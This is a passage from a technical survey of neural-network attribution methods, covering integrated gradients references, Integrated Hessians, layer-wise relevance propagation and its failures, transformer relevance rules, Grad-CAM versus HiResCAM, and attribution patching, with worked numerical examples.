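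Expected gradients averages over references drawn from the training images. The attributions add up to the photograph's score minus the average score of those images, so they explain how this photograph differs from typical ones. The calculation needs more samples to converge than it would with a single reference. *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, a 2023 paper on choosing references, argues that expected gradients often gives irrelevant background too much importance. One likely reason is that ordinary background pixels differ from the same pixels in most training images.

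Sturmfels and colleagues compared these options but did not name a best one. They took 1,000 correctly classified images, removed the pixels with the highest attributions and recorded how fast the score fell. References from training images or uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred reference did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that the test favours references that match the way it removes information. When they instead removed a box around the centre of each map, all the references did about equally well, and only slightly better than a map of random noise.

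### Other paths

The path matters partly because most of the change in the score can happen on a short stretch of it. Sturmfels and colleagues plotted the score as a photograph brightened from black. The score rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so the attributions came largely from very dark versions of the photograph, which are unlike the training images.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) changes the least important pixels first instead of brightening all of them equally. In the paper's flower pot example, this left less noise outside the pot. Completeness still holds, but linearity generally fails because the path now depends on the network. Lundstrom and colleagues mention another path, which starts from a blurred photograph and gradually sharpens it. This path can give credit to a black pixel next to bright ones, because that pixel is grey in the blurred version. No monotone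 path from a black image can do so, since the pixel stays at 0 throughout. Sarpong and Commey also list paths defined by a generative model.

### References for text

A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a vector called an embedding. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from a reference embedding to the token's embedding and gives each entry of the vector a score. Adding up these scores gives one number per token. Sundararajan and colleagues used a vector of zeros as the reference. No word has this embedding, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero. Using this reference, they found that a question classifier treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

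*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considers four reference inputs for the language model RoBERTa: zeros, the mask token, the padding token that fills unused positions, and the mean of all embeddings. The special tokens that mark the start and end of the text stay unchanged, so they get no credit. The paper also describes a sequential version that masks one word at a time and leaves the rest in place. By completeness, a word's total in this version must equal the drop in score from masking it. This makes it the same as leave-one-out, with the same weakness when two words are redundant.

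*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) studies models that take both text and images. Its reference input replaces the user's text with padding tokens and the image with a black one. The paper then compares the total size of the attributions for the text and for the image. The result depends on both references, and there is no common scale for judging whether padding tokens and a black image are equally empty.

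Whether a reference represents absence also depends on how the model was trained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a diffusion language model, which is trained to fill in masked tokens and so learns to treat the mask as "no information here". Models that generate one token after another have no such token, and the paper argues that zeros and padding are unfamiliar inputs to them. This is a good reason to prefer the mask where one exists, but training includes only masks and words, not the mixtures of the two along the line between them. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead draws the line between hidden-layer activations with the prompt masked and those with it present. It repeats this at each step of generation to follow how each token's influence changes.

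The evidence on how well integrated gradients works for ordinary large language models is mixed. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) concludes that it performs poorly. It reports that the straight path from zero distorts attributions because part of the path lies outside what the model has learned to process. *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients more reliable than plain gradients or SmoothGrad, both for language models and for models that also take images. These findings are compatible, since the best of three gradient methods may still be poor. Neither paper is a neutral test, because *Jacobian Scopes* compares integrated gradients with its own method and *GrAInS* uses attributions to steer a model's behaviour.

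### Pairs of features

Even with an agreed reference and path, one number per feature cannot show whether features act together. Three different functions give each feature 0.5 at (1, 1) with the reference (0, 0):

| score | integrated gradients, each feature | fall when one feature is removed | interaction | main effect, each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1·x2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
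| the small network | 0.5 | 0 | −0.17 | 0.67 |

The product requires both features, the average requires neither in particular, and the small network requires only one of them, no matter which. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to 1, so a method that outputs only two numbers has to divide the joint effect between them.

The last two columns come from Integrated Hessians, a method that Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced to report pairs. An integrated-gradients attribution is itself a function of the input, so they apply integrated gradients to it a second time. This measures how much feature j contributed to the attribution of feature i. For two different features the result is

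(xi − ri) × (xj − rj) × average of s × t × Hij(r + s × t × (x − r))

over all s and t from 0 to 1. Hij is the second derivative, the rate at which the gradient entry for feature i changes as feature j changes. For the product, H12 is 1 everywhere and s × t averages 1/4. The main effect is what remains of a feature's attribution after subtracting its interactions, here 0.5 − 0.25. The interaction counts twice, once for each feature, so the product's total is 4 × 0.25 = 1.

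The sign of the interaction shows whether two features are complementary or redundant. A feature's main effect can include part of its joint effect with other features, so it doesn't measure what the feature does alone. In the product, x1 has no effect without x2, but its main effect is 0.25 because the method assigns half of the joint effect to the main effects.

A ReLU network has second derivatives of zero inside every linear region, so the formula would give no interactions. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation, log(1 + exp(βz))/β, which approaches the ReLU as β grows. The network needs no retraining. The small network's interaction tends to −0.17 as β grows.

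Interactions are most informative when effects cancel. For example, the function x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 is 1 if exactly one feature is on and 0 if both or neither are. At (1, 1), integrated gradients gives both features 0, as if neither mattered. Integrated Hessians gives each feature a main effect of 0.5 and an interaction of −0.5 with the other.

Janizek and colleagues found a similar pattern in the sentence "this movie was not bad". A pretrained language model, DistilBERT, rated it positive with 98.2% confidence and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network rated it negative with 97.6% confidence and had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". In simulated data with known interactions, their method was better at finding the important pairs than every alternative except a sampled version of the Shapley Interaction Index, which needed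 far more computation. The index, which extends the Shapley value to pairs, would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each.

Integrated Hessians is slower than competing methods for a handful of features but faster for hundreds of features, because software can compute many second derivatives in parallel. The number of pairs still grows with the square of the number of features. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs, too many to read even if a computer could produce them. Pairs also don't capture every joint effect. For x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), all nine entries in the matrix, including the main effects, are 1/9, although no pair of features can raise the score without the third.

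## Expanding layer by layer: relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition

Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. It explains a prediction layer by layer, with one forward pass and one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients treats the network as a single function and may need hundreds of gradient evaluations. LRP starts with the output score, divides it among the neurons of the last hidden layer, divides each neuron's share among the neurons in the layer below, and continues down to the input features. Each neuron's share is called its relevance. The relevances in each layer add up to the output score, a property called conservation. This is LRP's version of completeness, except that the total is the score itself instead of its difference from the score at a reference input.

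Conservation does not determine how to divide the score. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, note that a map giving every pixel an equal share conserves the score, and so does a map giving all of it to the first pixel. LRP's simplest rule divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to the neuron's sum:

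relevance passed from neuron j to input i = Rj × xi·wij / (x1·w1j + x2·w2j + …)

Here Rj is the relevance of neuron j and wij is the weight from input i to neuron j. If an input feeds several neurons, its relevance is the sum of what it receives from each.

A ReLU neuron with weights 3 and −1 and no bias outputs 3 − 2 = 1 at the input (1, 2). If its relevance is also 1, the first input gets a relevance of 3 and the second gets −2.

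The relevance values can become very large when contributions nearly cancel. At (1, 2.9) the sum is only 0.1, so a neuron with a relevance of 1 passes on 30 and −29. The epsilon rule limits this by adding a small constant to the denominator. With a constant of 0.1, the inputs get 15 and −14.5, which add up to only 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost. The alpha-beta rule divides the relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions. It then multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative ones by β, where α − β = 1. With α = 2 and β = 1, the neuron passes on 2 and −1 at either point. Users typically chose these constants by looking at the resulting maps, and Montavon and colleagues wanted a better justification.

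### The rules as Taylor expansions

Deep Taylor decomposition is based on a Taylor expansion around a root point, a reference input at which the function is zero. In one illustration, the input is a photograph of a building and the root point is the same photograph with the building blurred. A good root point removes the object and changes as little else as possible. But finding the nearest root of a deep network requires a slow search that may not succeed.

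Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands each neuron separately. An active ReLU neuron with two inputs computes w1x1 + w2x2 + b, which is 0 at a root point r. Subtracting the two gives

output = w1 × (x1 − r1) + w2 × (x2 − r2)

and each product is the relevance of one input. For the neuron with weights 3 and −1, every point with r2 = 3r1 is a root, and different roots lead to different rules.

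| rule | root point | relevance of x1 | relevance of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| proportional | (0, 0) | 3 | −2 |
| z-plus | (2/3, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| w-squared | (0.7, 2.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| z-B, for inputs from 0 to 3 | (0.75, 2.25) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| gamma, with γ = 1 | (0.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Every row adds up to 1, but the rules disagree even on whether x2 counted for or against the output.

The z-plus rule lowers only the inputs with positive weights until the output reaches 0. This divides the relevance in proportion to the positive contributions, as the alpha-beta rule does with α = 1 and β = 0. Montavon and colleagues use it for layers that follow a ReLU, whose inputs are never negative. The z-plus rule cannot show evidence against a class. Here it assigns x2 no relevance, although setting x2 to 0 would triple the output.

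The w-squared rule takes the nearest root and divides the relevance in proportion to the squared weights, here 9 to 1. It gives x2 a small positive relevance because x2 is 2.1 at the root, and lowering it to 2 raises the output. The z-B rule is for pixels, whose values have a minimum and a maximum. It searches for a root toward an image in which pixels with positive weights are at their minimum and those with negative weights are at their maximum.

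Montavon, Binder and colleagues added the gamma rule in a 2019 overview of LRP. The rule multiplies each positive weight by 1 + γ before distributing relevance proportionally. With γ = 1, contributions of 3 and −2 become 6 and −2, and dividing by their sum of 4 gives shares of 1.5 and −0.5. The gamma rule is the same as the proportional rule when γ = 0 and approaches z-plus as γ grows.

The range of possible inputs helps to choose between these rules but does not settle the choice, because any two relevances that add up to 1 correspond to some root of this neuron. For example, relevances of −99 and 100 correspond to the root (34, 102), which is a valid input for a layer that follows a ReLU. Montavon and colleagues narrow the choice by preferring maps without negative values. They acknowledge that this preference assumes the model has found no contradictory evidence.

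Inside a deep network, a neuron's relevance also depends on the layers above it. Montavon and colleagues treat this relevance as the neuron's output multiplied by a factor that barely changes with the neuron's inputs. This lets them apply the rules for a single neuron at every layer. They use the z-plus rule in every layer except the first, where they use w-squared or z-B.

They tested the method on a small network trained to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The maps placed most of the relevance on the correct digit. Expanding the whole network around its nearest root lost a large fraction of the score, while deep Taylor decomposition conserved it. But the rules guarantee conservation, so this result doesn't show that the maps are faithful. For photographs, the evidence was visual, with maps that highlighted a shark's dorsal fin and a motorbike's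 wheels.

### DeepLIFT and implementation invariance

DeepLIFT passes back differences from a reference input instead of the score itself. One version, the Rescale rule, replaces the gradient of each ReLU with the change in its output divided by the change in its input.

This solves the saturation problem in the small network f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio of output change to input change is 1/2. Multiplying this ratio by the two weights of −1 on each feature's path to the output gives each feature 1/2. The proportional rule gives both features 0, as gradient times input did.

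Sources disagree on whether such methods satisfy implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that LRP and DeepLIFT fail it. But Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) note in *When Explanations Lie* that in networks made only of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, the proportional rule is the same as gradient times input. Gradient times input satisfies implementation invariance, because two networks that compute the same function have the same gradient wherever it exists.

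The disagreement comes from the biases. The two equivalent networks that Sundararajan and colleagues compared each contain a constant of −1. If this constant receives its own share of the relevance, the proportional rule assigns 3 and −1 to the features in both networks at the input (3, 1). If all the relevance goes to the features, the rule assigns them 1.5 and −0.5 in one network and 2 and −1 in the other. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also gives these last two pairs.

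The z-plus rule fails even without biases. For the score x1 + x2 at (1, 1), it assigns each feature a relevance of 1. If the network computes the same score in the form (x1 + 2x2) − x2, the rule assigns all the relevance to the bracketed term, and the features get 2/3 and 4/3.

### Maps that ignore the later layers

A more serious problem is that many of these rules produce nearly the same map for every class. Sixt and colleagues traced this to the absence of negative numbers. At each layer, the z-plus rule multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. They prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns all point in the same direction. The explanation then has the same pattern whatever the starting relevances.

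A two-neuron example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each layer multiplies the relevances by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Dividing by 3 at each step would conserve the total relevance without changing the proportions. An explanation of "cat" starts from (1, 0) and an explanation of "dog" from (0, 1).

| layers passed | "cat" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) |
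| 4 | (41, 40) | (40, 41) |
| 8 | (3281, 3280) | (3280, 3281) |

After eight layers, both explanations divide the relevance almost equally between the two neurons. Negative entries can prevent this. If the rows are (2, −1) and (1, 2), the two explanations stay at right angles through any number of layers.

Sixt and colleagues tested real networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper image classifier, on 200 images each. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. The similarity was very close to 1 for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. On VGG-16, z-plus produced almost the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in a photograph showing both animals. The affected methods' maps also hardly changed when the later layers had random weights.

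They also started the backward pass from random relevances at a late layer and measured whether the results converged to the same direction. For all the methods that alter backpropagation, the results had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, except for the proportional rule, DeepLIFT and, on VGG-16, the alpha-beta rule with the large constants α = 5 and β = 4. The usual constants, α = 2 and β = 1, did not prevent the convergence. Larger constants can, but they make the maps noisy.

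DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because its positive and negative relevances influence each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence for their explanation.

These results show that the affected methods cannot explain why a network chose one class over another. The maps may still help locate informative parts of an image, since they depend on the input and the earlier layers. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local details are predictive and the scan contains little conflicting evidence. They suggest the problem went unnoticed partly because standard test photographs usually contain a single object. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes interpreting such maps as showing which input information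 the network used, which is a weaker claim than an attribution score for each input.

### Does the Taylor expansion justify the rules?

Sixt and colleagues explained why the maps fail, but not what was wrong with the theory behind them. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) examine that theory and identify a dilemma in choosing the root points.

If each layer's root point stays fixed while its input changes slightly, the method reduces to

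relevance of feature i = gi × (xi − ri)

apart from any relevance left at the root point itself. Here gi is the ordinary gradient entry at the input. With a root at zero and no relevance left there, this is gradient times input. The recursion through the layers then adds nothing, although Montavon and colleagues designed it to be more stable than the gradient.

If the root point moves with the input, its rate of change enters the formula. The theory doesn't restrict this rate, and Sixt and Landgraf prove that a suitable choice of roots can therefore justify any explanation. Even the single neuron had some of this freedom, since one of its roots gave relevances of −99 and 100. In a deep network, this freedom grows with each layer. The theory therefore supports the z-plus rule no more than any other, so deriving the rule from a Taylor expansion doesn't show that it is faithful.

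The dilemma applies even if every root point is valid, which Sixt and Landgraf doubt. In a ReLU network, a first-order expansion is exact only if the root point and the input lie in the same linear region. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 1) outputs 0 at x = 0, as a root requires, but its gradient there is also 0, so an expansion at that point explains none of the neuron's output of 2 at x = 3.

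To see how often the rules choose valid roots, they built a network with three layers of ten neurons and random weights, and ran it on 1,000 random inputs. They checked whether the network had the same gradient at the root as at the input, which is necessary but not sufficient for the two points to be in the same linear region. Only 38.70% of the roots chosen by the gamma rule with γ = 1 met this condition, although the theory requires all of them to. At 13.85% of the roots, the network gave exactly the same output as at the input, so the difference between the two points cannot explain the output.

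The network was small and untrained, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often the problem occurs in practice, but they do refute the claim that the rules always find valid roots. Sixt and Landgraf expect the problem to be worse in deeper networks because these have many more linear regions. One could still defend the rules as useful approximations, since Montavon and colleagues assumed only that certain factors were roughly constant. The case for LRP would then have to rest on tests of its explanations instead of on Taylor's theorem.

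### Combining rules

Practitioners responded to the insensitive maps by using different rules in different layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2019) applied the proportional rule in the final, fully connected layers and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters. The 2019 overview of LRP recommended a similar combination of the proportional, epsilon and gamma rules. With these combinations, the final layers can pass back negative relevance, which distinguishes the classes.

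This helps, but only coarsely. Sixt and colleagues found that randomising the later layers of VGG-16 did change such maps, but mostly by making whole areas brighter or darker. The fine detail within each area kept the same pattern. Sixt and Landgraf compare this to adjusting a fixed map on a grid. If the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, the final layers can adjust 64 areas but cannot change which details stand out inside them.

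Even this did not solve the problem in ResNet-50. The network averages over all positions before its final layer, so every position starts with the same information, and the filters in its last convolutional layers cover much of their 7 by 7 maps. Another approach subtracts the map for the other classes from the map for the chosen class. This makes the small differences between them visible, but Sixt and colleagues argue that the underlying maps still converge.

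Combined rules are therefore better than z-plus alone for identifying which region of an image supported a class, but they are less suitable for identifying which details did. Sixt and Landgraf also found that the z-plus map hardly changed when they chose a different answer to explain, in a network tested on the CLEVR-XAI benchmark of questions about synthetic scenes.

### Gates in recurrent networks

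The rules so far divide a sum, but many networks also multiply signals together. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, multiplies its signals by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each signal passes. The network computes the gates from the input as well, so both the signal and its gate depend on the words in a sentence.

Leila Arras and colleagues extended LRP to LSTMs in 2017. When a gate multiplies a signal, their rule gives all the product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate. For example, if a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4 and the product has a relevance of 2, the signal receives all 2. This conserves the total relevance and avoids having to split it between the two factors. On a network that classified the sentiment of sentences, the method gave better results than a gradient-based one.

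The rule assigns no relevance to the gate, which can be misleading when a word acts mainly through a gate. For example, if "not" closes the gate that would have let "good" through, it receives no relevance for doing so. Sixt and colleagues add that a recurrent network with its steps written out is an ordinary deep network, so z-plus should converge in recurrent networks too. The LSTM work used the proportional rule, which does not have that problem.

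### Attention layers in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, multiply signals together in two places. An attention layer first multiplies vectors called queries and keys to get a logit for each position, and a softmax converts the logits into attention weights. The layer then multiplies these weights by vectors called values and adds up the results.

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early use of LRP in transformers, measured the importance of attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, but did not carry relevance back to the input words. CP-LRP (Ali and colleagues, 2022) carries it back to the input. It holds the attention weights fixed and sends all the relevance through the values, much as the LSTM rule sends it through the signal. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object that this leaves out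 part of the computation, because the attention weights also depend on the input. Their method gives half of each product's relevance to the weight and half to the value.

For example, suppose that two positions have attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of 4 and −4, so the layer's output is 3 − 1 = 2. CP-LRP gives the two values relevances of 3 and −1. AttnLRP gives them 1.5 and −0.5 and gives the same amounts to the two attention weights. It then passes the relevance of the weights through the softmax using a Taylor expansion at the actual logits:

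relevance of logit i = zi × (Ri − ai × total R)

Here zi is the logit, ai is the attention weight, Ri is the relevance of that weight, and total R is the sum of these relevances. The weights in the example come from logits of 1.1 and 0, which receive relevances of 0.82 and 0. The remaining 0.18 goes to a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues argue that a softmax needs this term because, when all the logits are zero, it still gives every position an equal, non-zero weight. Ali and colleagues prefer strict conservation, but Achtibat and colleagues report that most ways of enforcing it in the softmax can make the calculation numerically unstable.

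The softmax rule has a weakness similar to that of gradient times input. Adding 1 to both logits leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the relevances become about 1.57 and −0.75. The total is still 0.82, but the second position now appears to count against the output.

For the linear layers, AttnLRP uses the epsilon rule in language models and the gamma rule in vision transformers, where gradients are noisier. Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than the alternatives in tests on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, and needed about as much computation as one backward pass. It also assigns relevance to neurons inside the network. For the prompt "Ice bears live in the", they removed the answer "Arctic" by switching off the corresponding neuron, and produced "Desert" or "Candy Store" by activating the neurons for those answers. These interventions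 are evidence that the neurons mattered for the answer, but they do not test how AttnLRP divides relevance among the words.

### When transformer rules disagree with leave-one-out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP's rule for products also violates implementation invariance. Its example is the score x1·x2·x3, which equals 24 at (2, 3, 4).

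| calculation | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP's rule for (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP's rule for x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| leave-one-out, setting one feature to 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The placement of the brackets does not affect the score but changes which feature gets the most credit. You et al. found the same effect in a small attention network without a softmax, trained on handwritten digits. Ordinary transformers have a softmax between the two multiplications, so the brackets cannot be moved in the same way. For these models, the result gives reason to doubt the rule but does not establish how large the error is.

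You et al. then compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP on BERT, a transformer language model, using two sets of film reviews. CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out, although AttnLRP scores better in tests that insert or delete words in order of relevance. Holding the attention weights fixed helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rule for products could be more useful in the earlier ones.

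They suspect that the softmax rule causes part of the disagreement. If all the logits are equal because none of the words matters, the softmax still gives the words equal weights, and the rule may assign them relevance anyway. If the logits are large but similar, removing a word could have a large effect that an expansion at the current logits misses.

This diagnosis is reasonable, but leave-one-out is a flawed benchmark. It misses redundant words, and in the product above its attributions sum to 72 for a score of 24. Closer agreement with leave-one-out makes CP-LRP a better substitute for that method, but not necessarily a better account of how the model produced its answer. Users have good reason to prefer CP-LRP for finding which single word to remove, but including the words that determined where the model attended requires a rule that also passes relevance through the attention weights.

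Later work has mostly extended what the rules cover or made them easier to apply. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations applied LRP only inside the attention blocks and skipped the other main component, the feed-forward blocks. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that explanations also need to attribute relevance to word positions. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for the basic operations in a network's computation graph, so that a new type of layer does not need its own rule.

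*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements LRP for transformers as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, which requires only small changes to an ordinary backward pass. It averages the size of the resulting relevances over many inputs to estimate which variables influence a forecast. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP's rules while a model generates text, to try to reduce false statements about images. It uses relevance rather than gradients because gradients can shrink or grow through many layers, while conservation keeps relevances on the scale of the score.

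## Expanding at a hidden layer: class activation maps and attribution patching

A Taylor expansion can start from a hidden layer as well as from the input. Let a be the layer's activations, meaning the values it passes on, and g the gradient of the score with respect to them. Multiplying a and g entry by entry gives the hidden-layer version of gradient times input. Two popular tools use slight variants of this product. Grad-CAM applies it to image classifiers to show where in a photograph the evidence for a class lies, and attribution patching applies it to language models to find which internal components produced an answer.

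### From class activation mapping to Grad-CAM

A convolutional layer outputs a stack of feature maps. Each map is a small grid that records where in the image one filter found its pattern. Class activation mapping (CAM), which Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced, explains networks that average each of the last feature maps into one number and then add up the averages:

score = w1 × average of map 1 + w2 × average of map 2 + …

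Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) note in *Grad-CAM* that weighting the maps and adding them position by position before averaging gives the same score. The weighted sum at each position is the CAM value, which shows exactly how much that position contributed to the score.

CAM does not work for networks with fully connected layers between the feature maps and the score. Rebuilding VGG-16 without those layers and retraining it raised its classification error from 30.38% to 33.40%. Grad-CAM leaves the network as it is and obtains the weights from the gradient:

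1. Compute the gradient of the class's logit with respect to every entry of the last convolutional layer's feature maps.
2. Average the gradient over each map, which gives one weight per map.
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together.
4. Set negative values to zero, because these positions probably belong to other classes.
5. Enlarge the result, a 14 by 14 grid for VGG-16, to the size of the photograph.

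In a network that CAM can handle, the gradient is the same at every position of a feature map, so averaging it loses no information, and CAM and Grad-CAM produce the same heatmap.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well the maps locate objects. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM's box for the network's top prediction was wrong for 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% for plain gradient maps. Grad-CAM's maps also looked much like occlusion maps but took a small fraction of the computation. This resemblance is better evidence of faithfulness than the localization results, because a network may rely on something other than the object.

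The maps are coarse, so Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied them by guided backpropagation maps to add detail. The combined map for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes, which they interpret as evidence the network used. This interpretation seems doubtful. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation largely copies the image, whatever the class, so the stripes may be visible only because they are in the photograph.

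### What averaging hides

When the gradient differs between positions, averaging it can change the explanation. Suppose a network's last convolutional layer has two 2-by-2 feature maps, and the network's score is a weighted sum of their eight entries. The gradient at each entry is then that entry's weight.

| position | map 1 | gradient | map 2 | gradient | Grad-CAM before step 4 | gradient times activation |
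|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| top right | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −3 | 3 |
| bottom left | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| bottom right | 0 | 0 | 1 | −5 | −1 | −5 |

The average gradient is 1 for the first map and −1 for the second, so Grad-CAM subtracts the second map from the first. After it sets negative values to zero, the top left and bottom left are equally bright, although the bottom left contributes nothing to the score of 6 because its weight is zero. The top right contributes 3 but is dark. These Grad-CAM values would be correct for a network that averages each map and weights the averages by 4 and −4, but that network's score would be 0.

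The last column is HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin propose as a replacement for Grad-CAM in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020). It multiplies each activation by its own gradient, then adds up the maps. They prove that if a network has a single fully connected layer after its last feature maps, HiResCAM shows exactly what each position contributed to the score. This holds because the score is then linear in the feature maps, and the products are its terms. Applied to the pixels instead, HiResCAM would be gradient times input.

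The guarantee does not extend to VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers, so HiResCAM is only a first-order estimate there. ResNets and DenseNets average their feature maps before the final layer, which makes CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM identical on these networks. To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the averaging step.

Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of maps from the altered ResNet. For most object classes, they judged the Grad-CAM map larger, rounder and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM also overlapped better with the objects' outlines, at 31.8% compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. In these networks, Grad-CAM is therefore more plausible but less faithful than HiResCAM. The difference could matter in medicine. On chest scans, Grad-CAM made it look as if a network had used the heart and the body wall to detect lung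 abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

Even an exact account of the last feature maps does not identify the pixels that mattered. Each position in a late layer combines information from a large part of the image, but enlarging the map to the image's size assumes that this information came from the patch at the corresponding position. Draelos and Carin consider this acceptable because convolutional networks roughly preserve positions. This justifies using the map to find the approximate region that mattered, but not its exact borders.

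### Activation patching and its first-order estimate

Researchers who study language models often want to know which component produced an answer, such as one neuron or one attention head at one position in the text. Activation patching measures this directly. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use a prompt that names the city Barcelona and asks for its country, and a second prompt with Beijing in its place. The procedure runs the model on both, then runs it on the Barcelona prompt again with one component's activation copied from the Beijing run:

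effect of a component = score with the copied activation − original score

If copying one neuron's activation from the Beijing run into the Barcelona run makes "Spain" much less likely, the answer depended on that neuron. This is leave-one-out for a hidden component, with the Beijing prompt as the reference input. The model produces the copied value on a real prompt, whereas covering part of a photograph with a grey square creates an artificial input. Researchers also copy activations from the Barcelona run into the Beijing run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, rather than necessary for it.

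Every component needs its own run, and there are a great many components. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has about 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, therefore replaced the measurement with a first-order estimate:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) × gradient at a

Here a is the component's original activation and a′ is the copied one. If the activation is a vector, the estimate sums the products over its entries. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all components at once. If a′ is zero, the estimate is minus the gradient times the activation, the HiResCAM product with its sign reversed.

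In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the same estimate to the connections between components. Their method identified the parts of a model responsible for particular tasks better than existing automated methods, some of which patch connections one at a time.

### Saturation and cancellation

Attribution patching lets an experimenter test Taylor approximations unusually directly, by patching a component and comparing the true effect with the estimate. Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components.

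The first is saturation, mostly in attention layers. Suppose the score equals the attention weight of one position, and copying an activation lowers this position's attention logit from 5 to −5 relative to the only other position. The weight falls from 0.993 to 0.007, a change of −0.987. But at a logit of 5 the softmax is almost flat, with a slope of 0.0066, so attribution patching predicts a change of only −0.066. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all attention heads combined, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

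The second problem is cancellation. A component can affect the score directly and also through later layers, with opposite signs. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives −9.9 and a total of 0.1, so the component looks a tenth as important as it is. One remedy is to repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 10, which raises the average and makes the component less likely to be overlooked.

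In one experiment, blocking layers greatly improved the ranking of three neurons that attribution patching had missed. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation does not explain it, although indirect effects can also cancel one another.

Kramár and colleagues tested models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than any alternative they tried, and the two corrections improved it further. They compared only rankings and assumed that users would then patch the top components to verify them. False alarms do little harm in this procedure because verification exposes them. The results therefore support using attribution patching to choose which components to measure,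 but they do not show whether its estimates are accurate.

### How large the errors are and where they come from

Later studies did compare estimated effects with measured ones, with less favourable results. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studied models that control robots from images and written commands. For one of them, π0.5, it found no significant correlation between the estimated and measured effects (r = 0.089). When the experimenters changed the direction in a command, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the measured effect was negative. For the other types of change, the estimates were reasonable in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones.

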